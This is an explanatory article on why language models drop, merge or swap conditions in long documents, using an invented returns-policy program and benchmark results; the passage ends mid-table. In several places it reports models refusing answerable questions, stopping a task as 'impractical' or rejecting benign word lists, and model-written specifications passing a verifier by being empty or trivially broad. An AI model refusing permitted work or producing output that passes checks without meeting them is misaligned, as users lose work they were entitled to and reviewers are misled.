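# Why Language Models Merge or Drop Conditions in Long Documents

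## What does it mean for a model to merge or drop conditions?

People give large language models long, condition-filled documents, such as returns policies, software specifications, tax rules and safety manuals, and ask them to answer questions about the documents, act on them, or turn them into working code. A condition here is a requirement, rule or exception that can be checked separately and has its own trigger and consequence. Models sometimes leave a condition out, fuse two into one, or attach a detail of one to another, and the output often reads well enough that nobody notices. Researchers have studied parts of this problem under several names, such as instruction following, long-context retrieval and specification generation. Their experiments change different things and score different errors, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from the length of the document and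 how much from the number of conditions in it.

### How a model reads and writes

A model processes text in tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words are split into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that, for Gemini models, a token is about four characters and 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is all the text the model can draw on while it produces a response. The response also takes up room in the window, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

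Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, which by Google's rule of thumb is 600,000 to 800,000 English words. OpenAI's reference page for GPT-6 Astra lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. Almost any policy or rulebook fits in a window that large, so when a current model loses a condition, lack of room is rarely the reason.

A mechanism called attention sets how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. Each token has a fixed total weight to distribute, so a relevant token competes for that weight with everything else in the context window. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the input's length, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes a gradual loss of precision in long inputs to this growth. The post presents this as a working explanation and reports no experiment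 of its own.

The model writes its output one token at a time. Every token in the window can influence the next one, as the primer *Context Engineering* explains, including the answer so far. Suppose a model is turning a returns policy into code and has just written `days <=`. A number has to come next, and the policy may contain a dozen. To pick the right one, the model needs an internal link between the number and the product it belongs to, which researchers call binding. If the model picks the wrong number, it writes the rest of the code to fit that number, unless it goes back and corrects it.

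### One returns policy, four programs

Take an invented shop that sells only electronics and clothing. Its returns policy has three conditions. Electronics come back within 14 days and only unopened. Clothing comes back within 30 days, opened or not. Gifts earn store credit instead of money. A correct program needs only a few lines:

```python
def process_return(kind, days, opened, gift):
    if kind == "electronics":
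        accepted = days <= 14 and not opened
    else:  # clothing
        accepted = days <= 30
    if not accepted:
        return "refuse"
    return "store credit" if gift else "refund"
```

A merge puts two or more separate conditions into the output as one case. Here the model might write a single test for both kinds of product:

```python
def process_return(kind, days, opened, gift):
    accepted = days <= 30 and not opened
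    if not accepted:
        return "refuse"
    return "store credit" if gift else "refund"
```

The 30 days come from the clothing condition and the ban on opened goods from the electronics condition. Two inputs expose the mistake. A customer who brings back an opened shirt on day 20 should get a refund, and the program refuses. A customer who brings back an unopened phone on day 20 should get a refusal, and the program pays out. (A careful reader might also spot that `kind` no longer does anything.)

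An omission leaves no trace of a condition in the output. If the model forgets the gift rule, the last line of the correct program becomes `return "refund"` and nothing else changes. A swap attaches a detail of one condition to another, for example when the time limits trade places:

```python
    if kind == "electronics":
        accepted = days <= 30 and not opened
    else:  # clothing
        accepted = days <= 14
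```

Running the four programs on the same five returns gives this:

| Return | Correct | Merged | Gift rule omitted | Limits swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened electronics, day 10 | refund | refund | refund | refund |
| Opened clothing, day 20 | refund | **refuse** | refund | **refuse** |
| Unopened electronics, day 20 | refuse | **refund** | refuse | **refund** |
| Unopened clothing, day 20 | refund | refund | refund | **refuse** |
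| Unopened clothing, day 5, a gift | store credit | store credit | **refund** | store credit |

The merge and the swap give the same wrong answers on the two inputs that expose the merge. Only the unopened clothing on day 20 distinguishes the two programs. A tester who counts failures on a handful of inputs will therefore learn that the model made an error, but not which one.

The merged program is also right fairly often. There are 160 possible returns over the first 40 days after a purchase, counting two kinds of product, each opened or unopened, and leaving gifts aside. The program handles 114 of them correctly. It runs without an error message, and a reviewer who skims it will find a time limit, a check for opened goods and a line about store credit. If the same model then writes the tests from the same mistaken reading of the policy, the tests will pass.

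A formal specification is a machine-readable statement of what a program must do, and a verifier checks the program against it. *Path2Spec* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined specifications that an earlier tool had produced with the model GPT-3.5-turbo. One program had three branches, each with its own rule for the result, but the model wrote a single rule for all three. It said only that the result lies between the smallest and the largest integer the programming language allows. Every possible result meets that rule, so the verifier accepted it. Of the 107 pairs of input and output rules that passed verification, 37 were incomplete compared with versions written by people. Other specifications passed because they were empty and left the verifier nothing to check. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, but the three-branch example shows that a model can merge conditions even in a small program.

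Models also mix up conditions from different instructions. *The SIFo Benchmark* (2024), which gives models several instructions to carry out in order, describes a text-editing task in which the first instruction was to remove the word "the". Llama3-70B-Instruct removed "the" and also every "film", a word from the next instruction.

Code can also pass its tests while breaking ordinary rules. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) asked models to write short Python functions that followed up to six style rules, such as a maximum line length. As they added rules, the share of functions that passed their tests stayed fairly level, but the share that also obeyed every rule fell sharply.

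### Length, condition count and density

Length is the number of tokens in the input. Condition count is the number of conditions the model must honour at once. Density is the number of conditions, or other items that matter for the task, per unit of text.

Real documents mostly grow by gaining rules. When the invented shop starts to sell furniture, opens a branch abroad or extends its deadlines over the holidays, its policy gains a paragraph with a condition or two. Suppose the policy grows from 1,000 tokens with 10 conditions to 10,000 tokens with 100. If a model does well on the old policy and badly on the new one, a tester can't tell whether the length or the number of conditions is responsible, since both rose tenfold. The tester needs a third document that has only the original 10 conditions, padded to 10,000 tokens with text that sets no conditions. This document has the same number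 of conditions as the old policy and the same length as the new one, so only one of the two changes in each comparison. Density, the number of conditions divided by the length, changes in both.

Much of the evidence from realistic material lacks that extra document. For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 707 instructions from 50 real applications in which a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Success falls as the instructions get longer, and it also falls as the number of constraints rises. The models followed almost no instruction above 6,000 words completely, so Qi and colleagues advise against very long instructions. But the longest instructions in a collection like this probably also contain the most constraints, so either length or the number of constraints could explain both declines.

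*Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) has a similar weakness, though the error it counts is closer to a merge. Its system reads web pages about healthcare software and reports relations between organisations and products, each with a supporting quotation. The model spliced separate pieces of text together in 6 of 100 quotations when it had one relation to report in a call, and in 15 of 100 when it had four to seven. Pages that yield seven relations may well be longer than pages that yield one.

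In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) varied the number of rules and the length of the input in separate experiments. In the first, models wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, and by 80 rules almost no essay followed all of them. In the second, models answered questions about single facts as the input grew from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, including 20 questions that were identical at every length. Recall stayed close to perfect up to about 64,000 tokens. Adding rules seems to cause failures long before adding length does, but following rules while writing and finding one fact are different skills, so a direct comparison would need the same task in both experiments.

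Harada and colleagues kept each task description the same and added between one and ten instructions. This varies the count cleanly, but all the instructions apply to one piece of writing or code, so they can make each other harder to follow even when they don't contradict each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length in 97% of programs when that was the only style rule, and in 2% when there were five others. Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that nobody can tell from such data how much of the drop comes from a limit of the model and how much from a harder task. The returns policy doesn't have this problem, since accepting opened clothing makes it no harder to refuse opened phones. Many policies and rulebooks are like that, so results about essay-writing rules may not carry over to them.

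Kutomanov's own test avoids the difficulty by using a task without meaning. The model receives a stream of unrelated nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and has to rewrite the stream with every listed word replaced. No rule affects any other. The tester sets the number of rules, the number of different words and how often each word occurs, and can therefore change density while keeping the length of the text and the number of rules the same. With 10 rules and 1,000 words of text, the stream can consist of 100 different words, so that a tenth of it needs replacing, or of 20 different words, so that half of it does. GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. So density can matter by itself, at least for a small, older model on this kind of task.

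### Two ways to score, two kinds of checker

Most studies report per-condition accuracy, all-conditions accuracy or both. Harada and colleagues give the definitions. Let a test have *m* outputs with *n* conditions each, and let *s*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if output *i* honours condition *j* and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{per-condition accuracy} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij} \qquad \text{all-conditions accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

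The product is 1 only if the output satisfies every condition. The returns program without the gift rule satisfies two of the three conditions, so its per-condition accuracy is 67% and its all-conditions accuracy is zero. The merged program satisfies only the gift rule, so it scores 33% and zero. If the tester splits the electronics condition into a time limit and a ban on opened goods, the merged program satisfies two conditions out of four, because it rejects returns of opened phones. Unlike all-conditions accuracy, per-condition accuracy depends on how the tester divides the document into conditions. Neither score distinguishes omissions, merges and swaps.

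The gap between per-condition and all-conditions accuracy widens as conditions accumulate. If a model follows each condition 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all of 10 conditions about 60% of the time and all of 50 about 8% of the time. GPT-4o behaved much like this in the writing test by Harada and colleagues. According to Kutomanov's review, its per-condition accuracy fell from 0.94 with one instruction to 0.85 with ten, while its all-conditions accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.21. With independent failures, a per-condition accuracy of 0.85 would give an all-conditions accuracy of 0.20 for ten instructions.

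Failures can also cluster in the same answers. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints on a short text. Llama 3.1 405B satisfied 46.4% of individual constraints but only 12.4% of complete sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied fewer individual constraints (42.1%) but more complete sets (39.4%), because its failures tended to occur in the same answers. With eight constraints, the 15 models together satisfied 41% of individual constraints and 5.7% of complete sets. If each constraint had an independent 41% chance of being satisfied, all eight would be satisfied less than 0.1% of the time. The average includes strong and weak models, and the strong ones probably produced most of the complete successes.

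Tests also need a way to decide whether an output honours a condition. A programmatic check is code that applies a fixed rule, such as counting words, looking for a phrase, or running the returns program on an unopened phone at day 20. A judge model is another language model that reads the output and decides whether it complies. Judges can assess tone or meaning, which code handles badly, but they can pass far too many outputs. With five instructions, Harada and colleagues' programmatic check found that 57% of outputs followed all of them, while GPT-4o as judge passed 82%. With ten instructions, the figures were 21% and 66%. The judge's error grew with the number of instructions, which hid much of the decline the test was meant to measure. Vasileva considers using a judge model circular, since the judge must itself keep track of many constraints at once.

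Checks done by code can also be wrong. Kutomanov notes that those in IFEval, a widely used set of instructions that code can verify, can miss a required phrase if the model has put it in bold. For some constraints, Qi and colleagues use GPT-4o to find the relevant passage, such as a paper's abstract, and code to count its words. They use GPT-4o alone to judge constraints on style or content, so the success rates in *AGENTIF* may be somewhat too high, especially for the prompts with the most rules.

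## Does length alone hurt when the conditions stay the same?

Early research on long inputs mostly measured whether a model could find one fact. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues moved a fact to different places in a long input. Models from six families found it more reliably near the beginning or the end than in the middle. Needle tests, which plant a sentence in long, unrelated text and ask about it, became the usual check, and newer models soon scored close to 100% on them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, February 2025) made the test harder by using questions that share no words with the answer. For example, one question asks which character has been to Helsinki, while the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Scores on this test fell considerably as the text grew.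 A mild version of the same problem arises when a returns policy covers "electronics" and a customer brings in a phone.

These tests only measure whether a model can find information. A model could also find every condition it needs in a long document and then apply them wrongly. To test for that, researchers have to keep the problem the same and add text around it, as when the returns policy keeps its original 10 conditions but grows to 10,000 tokens.

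### The same problem with more text around it

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this with five models and four kinds of short problem. They split each problem into its evidence (everything the model needs to solve it) and its question. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In the main experiment, the filler came from unrelated essays by the investor Paul Graham.

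Three of the four kinds of problem came from standard tests of school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and short Python functions. Du and colleagues made the fourth, which lists 50 variables with a number for each and asks for the sum of three of them. This is the closest of the four to a rulebook, because the model has to pick the right three entries from 50 that look alike.

To check that the models could still find the evidence, Du and colleagues asked them in a separate run to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Mistral 7B, a small open model, copied 99% of the variable problems perfectly, but its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%. Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly both with and without the filler, but its accuracy on them fell from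 63% to 39%.

Du and colleagues summarise the losses as 13.9% to 85%. These figures match two individual results, both in percentage points. Mistral lost 13.9 points on multiple-choice questions with 7,500 tokens of filler, and Llama lost 85 points on variable sums with 30,000. Some losses were smaller, such as Llama's 12-point loss on school mathematics at 30,000 tokens. Retrieval was also imperfect in the 85-point case, since Llama's copying score on that task had dropped from 100% to 83%.

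Essays might distract a model even when they are irrelevant, so Du and colleagues repeated the test with blank spaces as filler. They also put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence sat directly next to the question. Finally they masked the filler, which prevents the model from giving it any attention at all. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama lost this many percentage points:

| Problem | Accuracy without filler | Essays in between | Spaces in between | Spaces before the evidence | Masked filler in between |
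|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | about 96% | 85 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| School mathematics | about 87% | 12 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Multiple choice | 63% | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Python functions | 57% | 48 | 32 | 18 | 50 |

The content of the filler mattered a great deal for the variable sums, especially at moderate lengths. Llama lost 59 points with 7,500 tokens of essays but only 8 with the same amount of blank space, so most of the loss at that length came from the essays' content. Moving the evidence next to the question cut the loss at 30,000 tokens from 48 points to 20. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama lost about 20 points regardless of what the filler was or where it was placed.

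The masked runs are the best evidence that length itself does harm. When the filler is masked, the model attends to exactly the same words as in the short version, only further apart. Llama still lost between 20 and 50 points, and Mistral between 8 and 34. Attention dilution can't be the cause, because the filler receives no attention. Du and colleagues point instead to a positional bias that models learn in training. Masking tens of thousands of tokens is unusual, though, and may itself hurt performance.

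One problem, for example, sets x1 to 100, x2 to x1 and x3 to x2 + 46, and asks for x3. After 25,000 blank spaces, the model restated the problem correctly and wrote that x2 equals 100. Three steps later it dropped that condition, concluding that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't answer.

It is less clear that the models retrieved values perfectly while solving the problems. Copying a list from top to bottom is easier than picking three entries out of it by name, so a model that copies all 50 variables correctly in one run may still use the wrong value for one of them when computing a sum in another. The accuracy score can't distinguish such a swap from bad arithmetic.

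Larger commercial models held up much better. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet using only blank spaces as padding, and left out the copying check because these models sometimes refused to recite. GPT-4o and Gemini got every variable sum right at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on multiple choice, while Gemini gained 6 points on mathematics. Claude's accuracy on multiple choice fell from 82% to about 15%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of Claude's responses probably weren't usable answers. Its other results are hard to use because the figures for variable sums and Python functions are identical, probably due to a misprint. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences may be noise.

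### Copying out the evidence first

If a long input hurts even when the filler is harmless, one remedy is to shorten it. Du and colleagues prompt the model to copy out the relevant text word for word, then start over with a prompt that contains only the copied text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 36% to 67%. It also raised accuracy from 71% to 76% with no filler, so a small part of the gain is unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained less, improving by at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, an established long-context test, and not at all on one of them at 128,000 tokens.

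The method works only if the model copies the right text. Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER comparison because their retrieval failures made the method less accurate than asking the question directly. In a long policy, a model might copy the rule on electronics but miss an exception twenty pages later. The second prompt would then omit the exception, so the model couldn't apply it.

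### What the extra text contains

In a real policy, the text around a rule is mostly other rules, so blank spaces and unrelated essays are poor substitutes for it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) comes closer to real documents. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model has less to read. It did release its code so that others can repeat the tests. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

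In most of its experiments, Chroma planted one sentence in a text and asked models the same question about it at eight text lengths, with the sentence in eleven positions. The models did worse as the text grew, and their accuracy fell faster when the planted sentence resembled the question less. The stronger models could answer even those questions when the text was short, so the indirect wording hurt them only in longer texts. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Chroma found that the position of the sentence made no notable difference.

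Chroma's test of similar but wrong answers is the experiment most relevant to conditions. The question asks for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer planted in the text is to write every week. Chroma added up to four sentences that resemble this answer but don't fit the question: the best advice from a college professor, the worst advice from the classmate, the best advice from a high school classmate, and advice the narrator no longer believes. One such sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The drop was larger in longer texts, so length and similar sentences seem to make each other's effects worse.

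A model that answers with the professor's advice has made a swap, much like a model that applies the electronics time limit to clothing. When they failed, Claude models more often said they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

Chroma also describes an earlier test, Latent List, in which a model tracks a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding the input with operations that cancel each other out hurt performance more than padding it with print statements. Neither kind of padding changes the final list, but a model can skip print statements, while it has to follow the cancelling operations to see that they make no difference. Rules that don't apply to a case are probably more like the cancelling operations, since the model has to read each one to find that out.

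All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left them in order. Chroma suspects that the structure of a text affects how attention works in long inputs, but has no explanation for the result. The result doesn't show that a shuffled rulebook would be easier to follow, because Chroma's planted sentence makes sense by itself, while a line such as "this does not apply to gifts" depends on the rule before it.

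Another experiment tested models on 306 questions about past chats, once with the whole chat history (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did much better with only the relevant parts. Letting the models reason before answering helped in both cases but didn't close the gap. One question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat didn't give the dates, although it did.

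The full chats also contain passages that look relevant but aren't, so this comparison measures the combined effect of length and similar material. The focused version is a best case, because Chroma took the relevant parts from the dataset's labels and corrected them by hand, which gives a better selection than retrieval software usually does.

Chroma also had the models copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, such as "apples" among thousands of "apple". This resembles an exception in a list of nearly identical rules. Every model did worse as the text got longer, and the models placed the different word correctly most often when it came early. But the output was as long as the input, so the decline could come from the length of either.

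### A growing book of invented facts

Eliav used newer models and much longer texts. The same five models that could hardly ever follow 80 writing rules at once answered questions about a made-up universe of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures. The names in this universe appear nowhere else, so a model can't know the answers from its training. Many entries share details, such as a discoverer, and each question is about one detail of one entry.

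In this experiment, the longer versions of the book contain more entries, from 34 in the shortest to 8,779 in the longest. The model still needs only one fact, but a longer book has more similar facts to confuse it with. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when a rulebook grows than of what padding does.

Eliav wrote the same facts in four formats: headings with bullet points, plain lines, running prose and tables. Scores were near-perfect up to about 64,000 tokens, but differences appeared at 128,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of the questions correctly from plain lines and between 82% and 87% from the other formats. This is the largest gap in the experiment, and it comes from one model at one length. The plain version was also the shortest, with about 94,000 tokens compared with 128,000 for the table, so length alone can't explain why Haiku did worst with it.

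No format was best overall. In the longest version, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain lines (87%) and worst with bullet points and prose (67%), while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 93% and 100% with all four formats. Each score is based on 20 questions, each asked three times, so one or two awkward questions can move it by several points. The lengths are also approximate. The version that Eliav labels 512,000 tokens has only 374,000 in plain lines.

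Near their limits, the models mostly declined to answer instead of making things up. Eliav asked 5,760 questions about facts that the book doesn't contain, and no model made up an answer. Other questions contained a mistake, such as asking whether a star is 500,000 kilometres wide when the book gives 412,000. The models agreed with the mistake at most 8.3% of the time for any combination of model, format and length. But Claude Haiku refused 90% of these questions at 128,000 tokens, up from none at 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 79% in the longest version, up from 15%. The other three models' refusal rates peaked between 15% and 36%.

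Eliav points out that this habit of refusing makes the result on invented facts look better, since a model that refuses every question can't invent anything. Refusals also account for many of the errors on ordinary questions. In the longest version with bullet points, three out of four of Sonnet 5's wrong answers were replies that it had too little information. The user can see this kind of omission, but when a model writes a program from a long document and drops a condition, there is usually no such message.

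### Where the strongest models stand

Most of the models in these experiments are old, and newer ones do far better on needle tests. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on an eight-needle test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with inputs of 512,000 to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges. The software developer Simon Willison said OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's ongoing challenges.

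This test is harder than an ordinary needle test because the model has to tell similar items apart. The input is a long conversation in which the user repeatedly makes similar requests, and the model has to return the response to a particular one, such as the third of eight.

The picture is less tidy on GraphWalks, a test that fills the context window with a network of nodes and one-way links. In one version the model has to list the parents of a node, meaning all nodes with a link to it. In the other it starts at a node and has to list all nodes exactly a certain number of steps away. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, gives these scores out of 100:

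| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | Steps away, 256,000 tokens | Steps away, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

The scores are F1 scores, which fall when the model omits a correct node or lists a wrong one. Mythos 5 lost little on the parents task but nearly 12 points on the other. As Chroma warns, a longer GraphWalks input is also a larger network, so the decline may not be due to length alone. If the model misses one link while following links step by step, it can also miss every node it would have reached through that link, so even a small rise in missed links could lower the score a lot.

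Both companies have since released stronger models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. These models may well handle long inputs better than the ones tested above.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the eight-needle test, which is good evidence that it can pick one item from several similar ones across half a million tokens. When a model this capable merges two rules in a ten-page policy, it probably could have found either rule if asked.

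A needle question, such as "What is the time limit for clothing?", tells the model which item to return, but a request to turn a shop's policy into a program does not. The model has to work out which passages are conditions, use all of them, and attach each time limit to the right product. It could answer the needle question correctly for every product and still write a program that applies one time limit to everything.

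Needle tests also score each item separately, like per-condition accuracy. A model with 96.3% accuracy per item can therefore still fail often on whole documents, though its accuracy on real conditions could be higher or lower than on needles.

Conditions also depend on each other, while the eight needles are separate responses that the model can tell apart by their order in the conversation. In a policy, one condition may override another or apply only after another has applied. The gift rule in the returns policy matters only once the shop has accepted the return, so a model that finds the rule still has to put it in the right place in the program.

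## What happens as the number of conditions grows?

A model that handles each condition just as well in a long policy as in a short one will still get more long policies wrong, because every condition is another chance to fail. Suppose it honours each condition with probability *p*, and success on one has no bearing on success on another. The chance that it honours all *N* of them is

$$P(\text{all } N) = p^N$$

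| Success rate per condition | 10 conditions | 40 conditions | 80 conditions | 500 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 1.7% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 61% |

To get an 80-condition policy completely right nine times out of ten, a model needs a success rate of about 99.87% per condition.

The formula treats all conditions as equally hard, which they rarely are. When Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one style rule at a time for its Python code, it always followed the rules on indentation and the licence notice. It kept to the maximum line length in 87% of programs and to the rule on the length of variable names in 79%. For the same average success rate, a model is always less likely to meet every condition if the rates are unequal. If it always meets 78 conditions and meets each of two others 60% of the time, its average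 is 99%, but it meets all 80 only 36% of the time, compared with 45% if it met each condition 99% of the time.

Two further assumptions are that *p* stays the same as conditions are added and that failures don't cluster. Most research on condition count bears on one or the other.

### From 500 keywords to 10,000

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test, IFScale, in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They took 500 words that a small model had difficulty producing from American companies' annual filings. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 of these words. Each word was one instruction, and code checked whether it appeared in the report.

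With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason at length before they answer, included nearly every word up to 150 or more, then began to omit some. For GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share included fell at a steady rate from the start. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, it fell steeply early on and levelled off between 7% and 15%. Jaroslawicz and colleagues call these shapes threshold, linear and exponential decay. None of them fits a constant *p*, which would give a flat line because the score is per-condition accuracy.

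Most errors were omissions. Jaroslawicz and colleagues counted a required word as modified if the report used only a close variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability", and as omitted if it used neither. With 500 required words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for every one it modified, while modifications made up a larger share of errors for o3 and o4-mini. The test can't detect merged or swapped conditions, because a keyword has no trigger or consequence for a model to mix up.

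The models failed more often on words late in the list than on early ones. The difference was small when the list was short, peaked at about 150 to 200 words, and shrank again beyond 300, when the models were failing on words from every part of the list. Putting the most important rules first may therefore help more with a moderately long list than with a very long one.

As the list grows, the required words also get harder to fit into a sensible report, which has little to do with keeping track of instructions. With 500 words on the list, o3 wrote reports of only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. Jaroslawicz and colleagues rejected reports that were just lists of words, and Kutomanov objects that having to fit all the words into one sensible text creates most of the difficulty.

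Newer models score far above 68%. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes how Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in 2026. Arize's results for three of the original models matched the earlier curves fairly closely. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 dipped once, at 4,000, but still included 99% at 5,000.

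With the largest numbers of conditions, the newer models often failed on the whole report. Gemini 3.1 Pro used its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical. Claude refused some lists because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter, until Arize removed the suspicious words.

Arize concludes that very long instruction files are now workable, though it acknowledges that a test of including words is only a proxy for following other kinds of instructions. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits about 50. Those omissions hardly matter in a business report, but a tax program missing 50 rules would be useless.

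### Phase transition or smooth decline?

GPT-5.5 does much worse when the conditions go beyond including given words. In Vasileva's test, once a text had to meet seven constraints, fewer than half of the model's texts met them all. Her 36 types of constraint include an exact number of paragraphs, sentences whose first letters spell a given word, and a ban on digits. Software removed combinations that no text could satisfy. At 12 constraints, it rejected about 98% of the combinations it drew, so the remaining sets are not a typical sample.

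Averaged over the 15 models, per-condition accuracy with *k* constraints follows a simple law:

$$\text{per-condition accuracy}(k) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

The models satisfied a single constraint about 72% of the time, and each added constraint multiplied that rate by 0.922. For eight constraints, this gives 72.0% × 0.922⁷, or about 41%, close to the measured 40.7%. Vasileva fitted this formula to the results for one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average.

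The average conceals large differences between models. The last column gives each model's own version of the 0.922:

| Per-condition accuracy | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Factor per added constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 0.973 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 0.977 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 0.947 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 0.863 |
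| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 28% | 12% | 12% | 0.721 |
| Fitted law, all 15 models | 72% | 56% | 41% | 29% | 0.922 |

How well a model handles one constraint poorly predicts how well it handles many. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second with a single constraint but eleventh overall. Output limits also cause some of the decline. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model rose from tenth place to second because it no longer used up its allowance on reasoning.

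All-conditions accuracy falls smoothly as constraints are added. On Vasileva's fit, each added constraint leaves about 69% of the previous value, so the largest loss in percentage points comes at the start. The paper's subtitle calls the pattern a phase transition, which in physics means an abrupt change at a critical point, as when water freezes. The fitted law has no such point, so the term is misleading for the average. Vasileva uses it for the widening gap between per-condition and all-conditions accuracy, and explains that gap as a simple result of multiplying numbers below one.

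Individual models decline less smoothly than the fitted law. GPT-5.5 lost 18 points between one and eight constraints and another 27 between eight and twelve. Claude Opus 4.7 improved slightly up to three constraints and fell steeply after seven. Both curves resemble the threshold decay in IFScale more than the fitted law, which looks smooth partly because it averages models that decline sharply at different points. However, neither model goes from reliable to useless in one step.

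Vasileva also measured whether failures tend to occur together. For every pair of constraints, she calculated a correlation that is 0 if failures on the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The average was only 0.067, and she concludes that failures are nearly independent. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that relies on the sentence count. Similarly, a program for the returns policy that gets the `opened` flag wrong will mishandle every rule about opened goods.

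The models satisfied all eight constraints in 5.7% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the constraints being nearly independent. The mix of strong and weak models explains only part of that rate. Raising each model's own accuracy to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5%, most of it from GPT-5.5. That is about a quarter of the measured rate, so successes and failures must cluster within texts, or some sets of constraints must be much easier than others, and probably both are true. Refusals cause some of the clustering, because a refusal usually breaks many constraints at once, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused in about half of the cases they failed. Vasileva takes the median correlation across models for each pair of constraints, so strong clustering in a few models barely shows.

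Models also often repeat the same mistake when a user reruns a failed request. Vasileva had three models write five texts for the same constraints and counted a success if any one of them satisfied the full set. This raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 points. If the attempts had been independent, it would have risen by 51 to 54 points. Asking a model to plan first made no consistent difference, and asking it to check and correct its text added between 0 and 11.5 points.

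### Eighty rules for one essay

Vasileva tests up to 12 rules, while Eliav tests from 10 to 160. Five of Eliav's rules apply to every essay: a word-count range, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence, an exact number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest name words to include or avoid. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules, and every essay was checked by code.

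If a rule's chance of success didn't depend on how many other rules there were, the results for 10 rules would predict those for 40. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all 10 rules in 93.8% of essays, so it should follow all 40 in 0.938 to the power 4, or about 77%:

| Essays that follow every rule | 10 rules | 40 rules, predicted | 40 rules, measured | 80 rules, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
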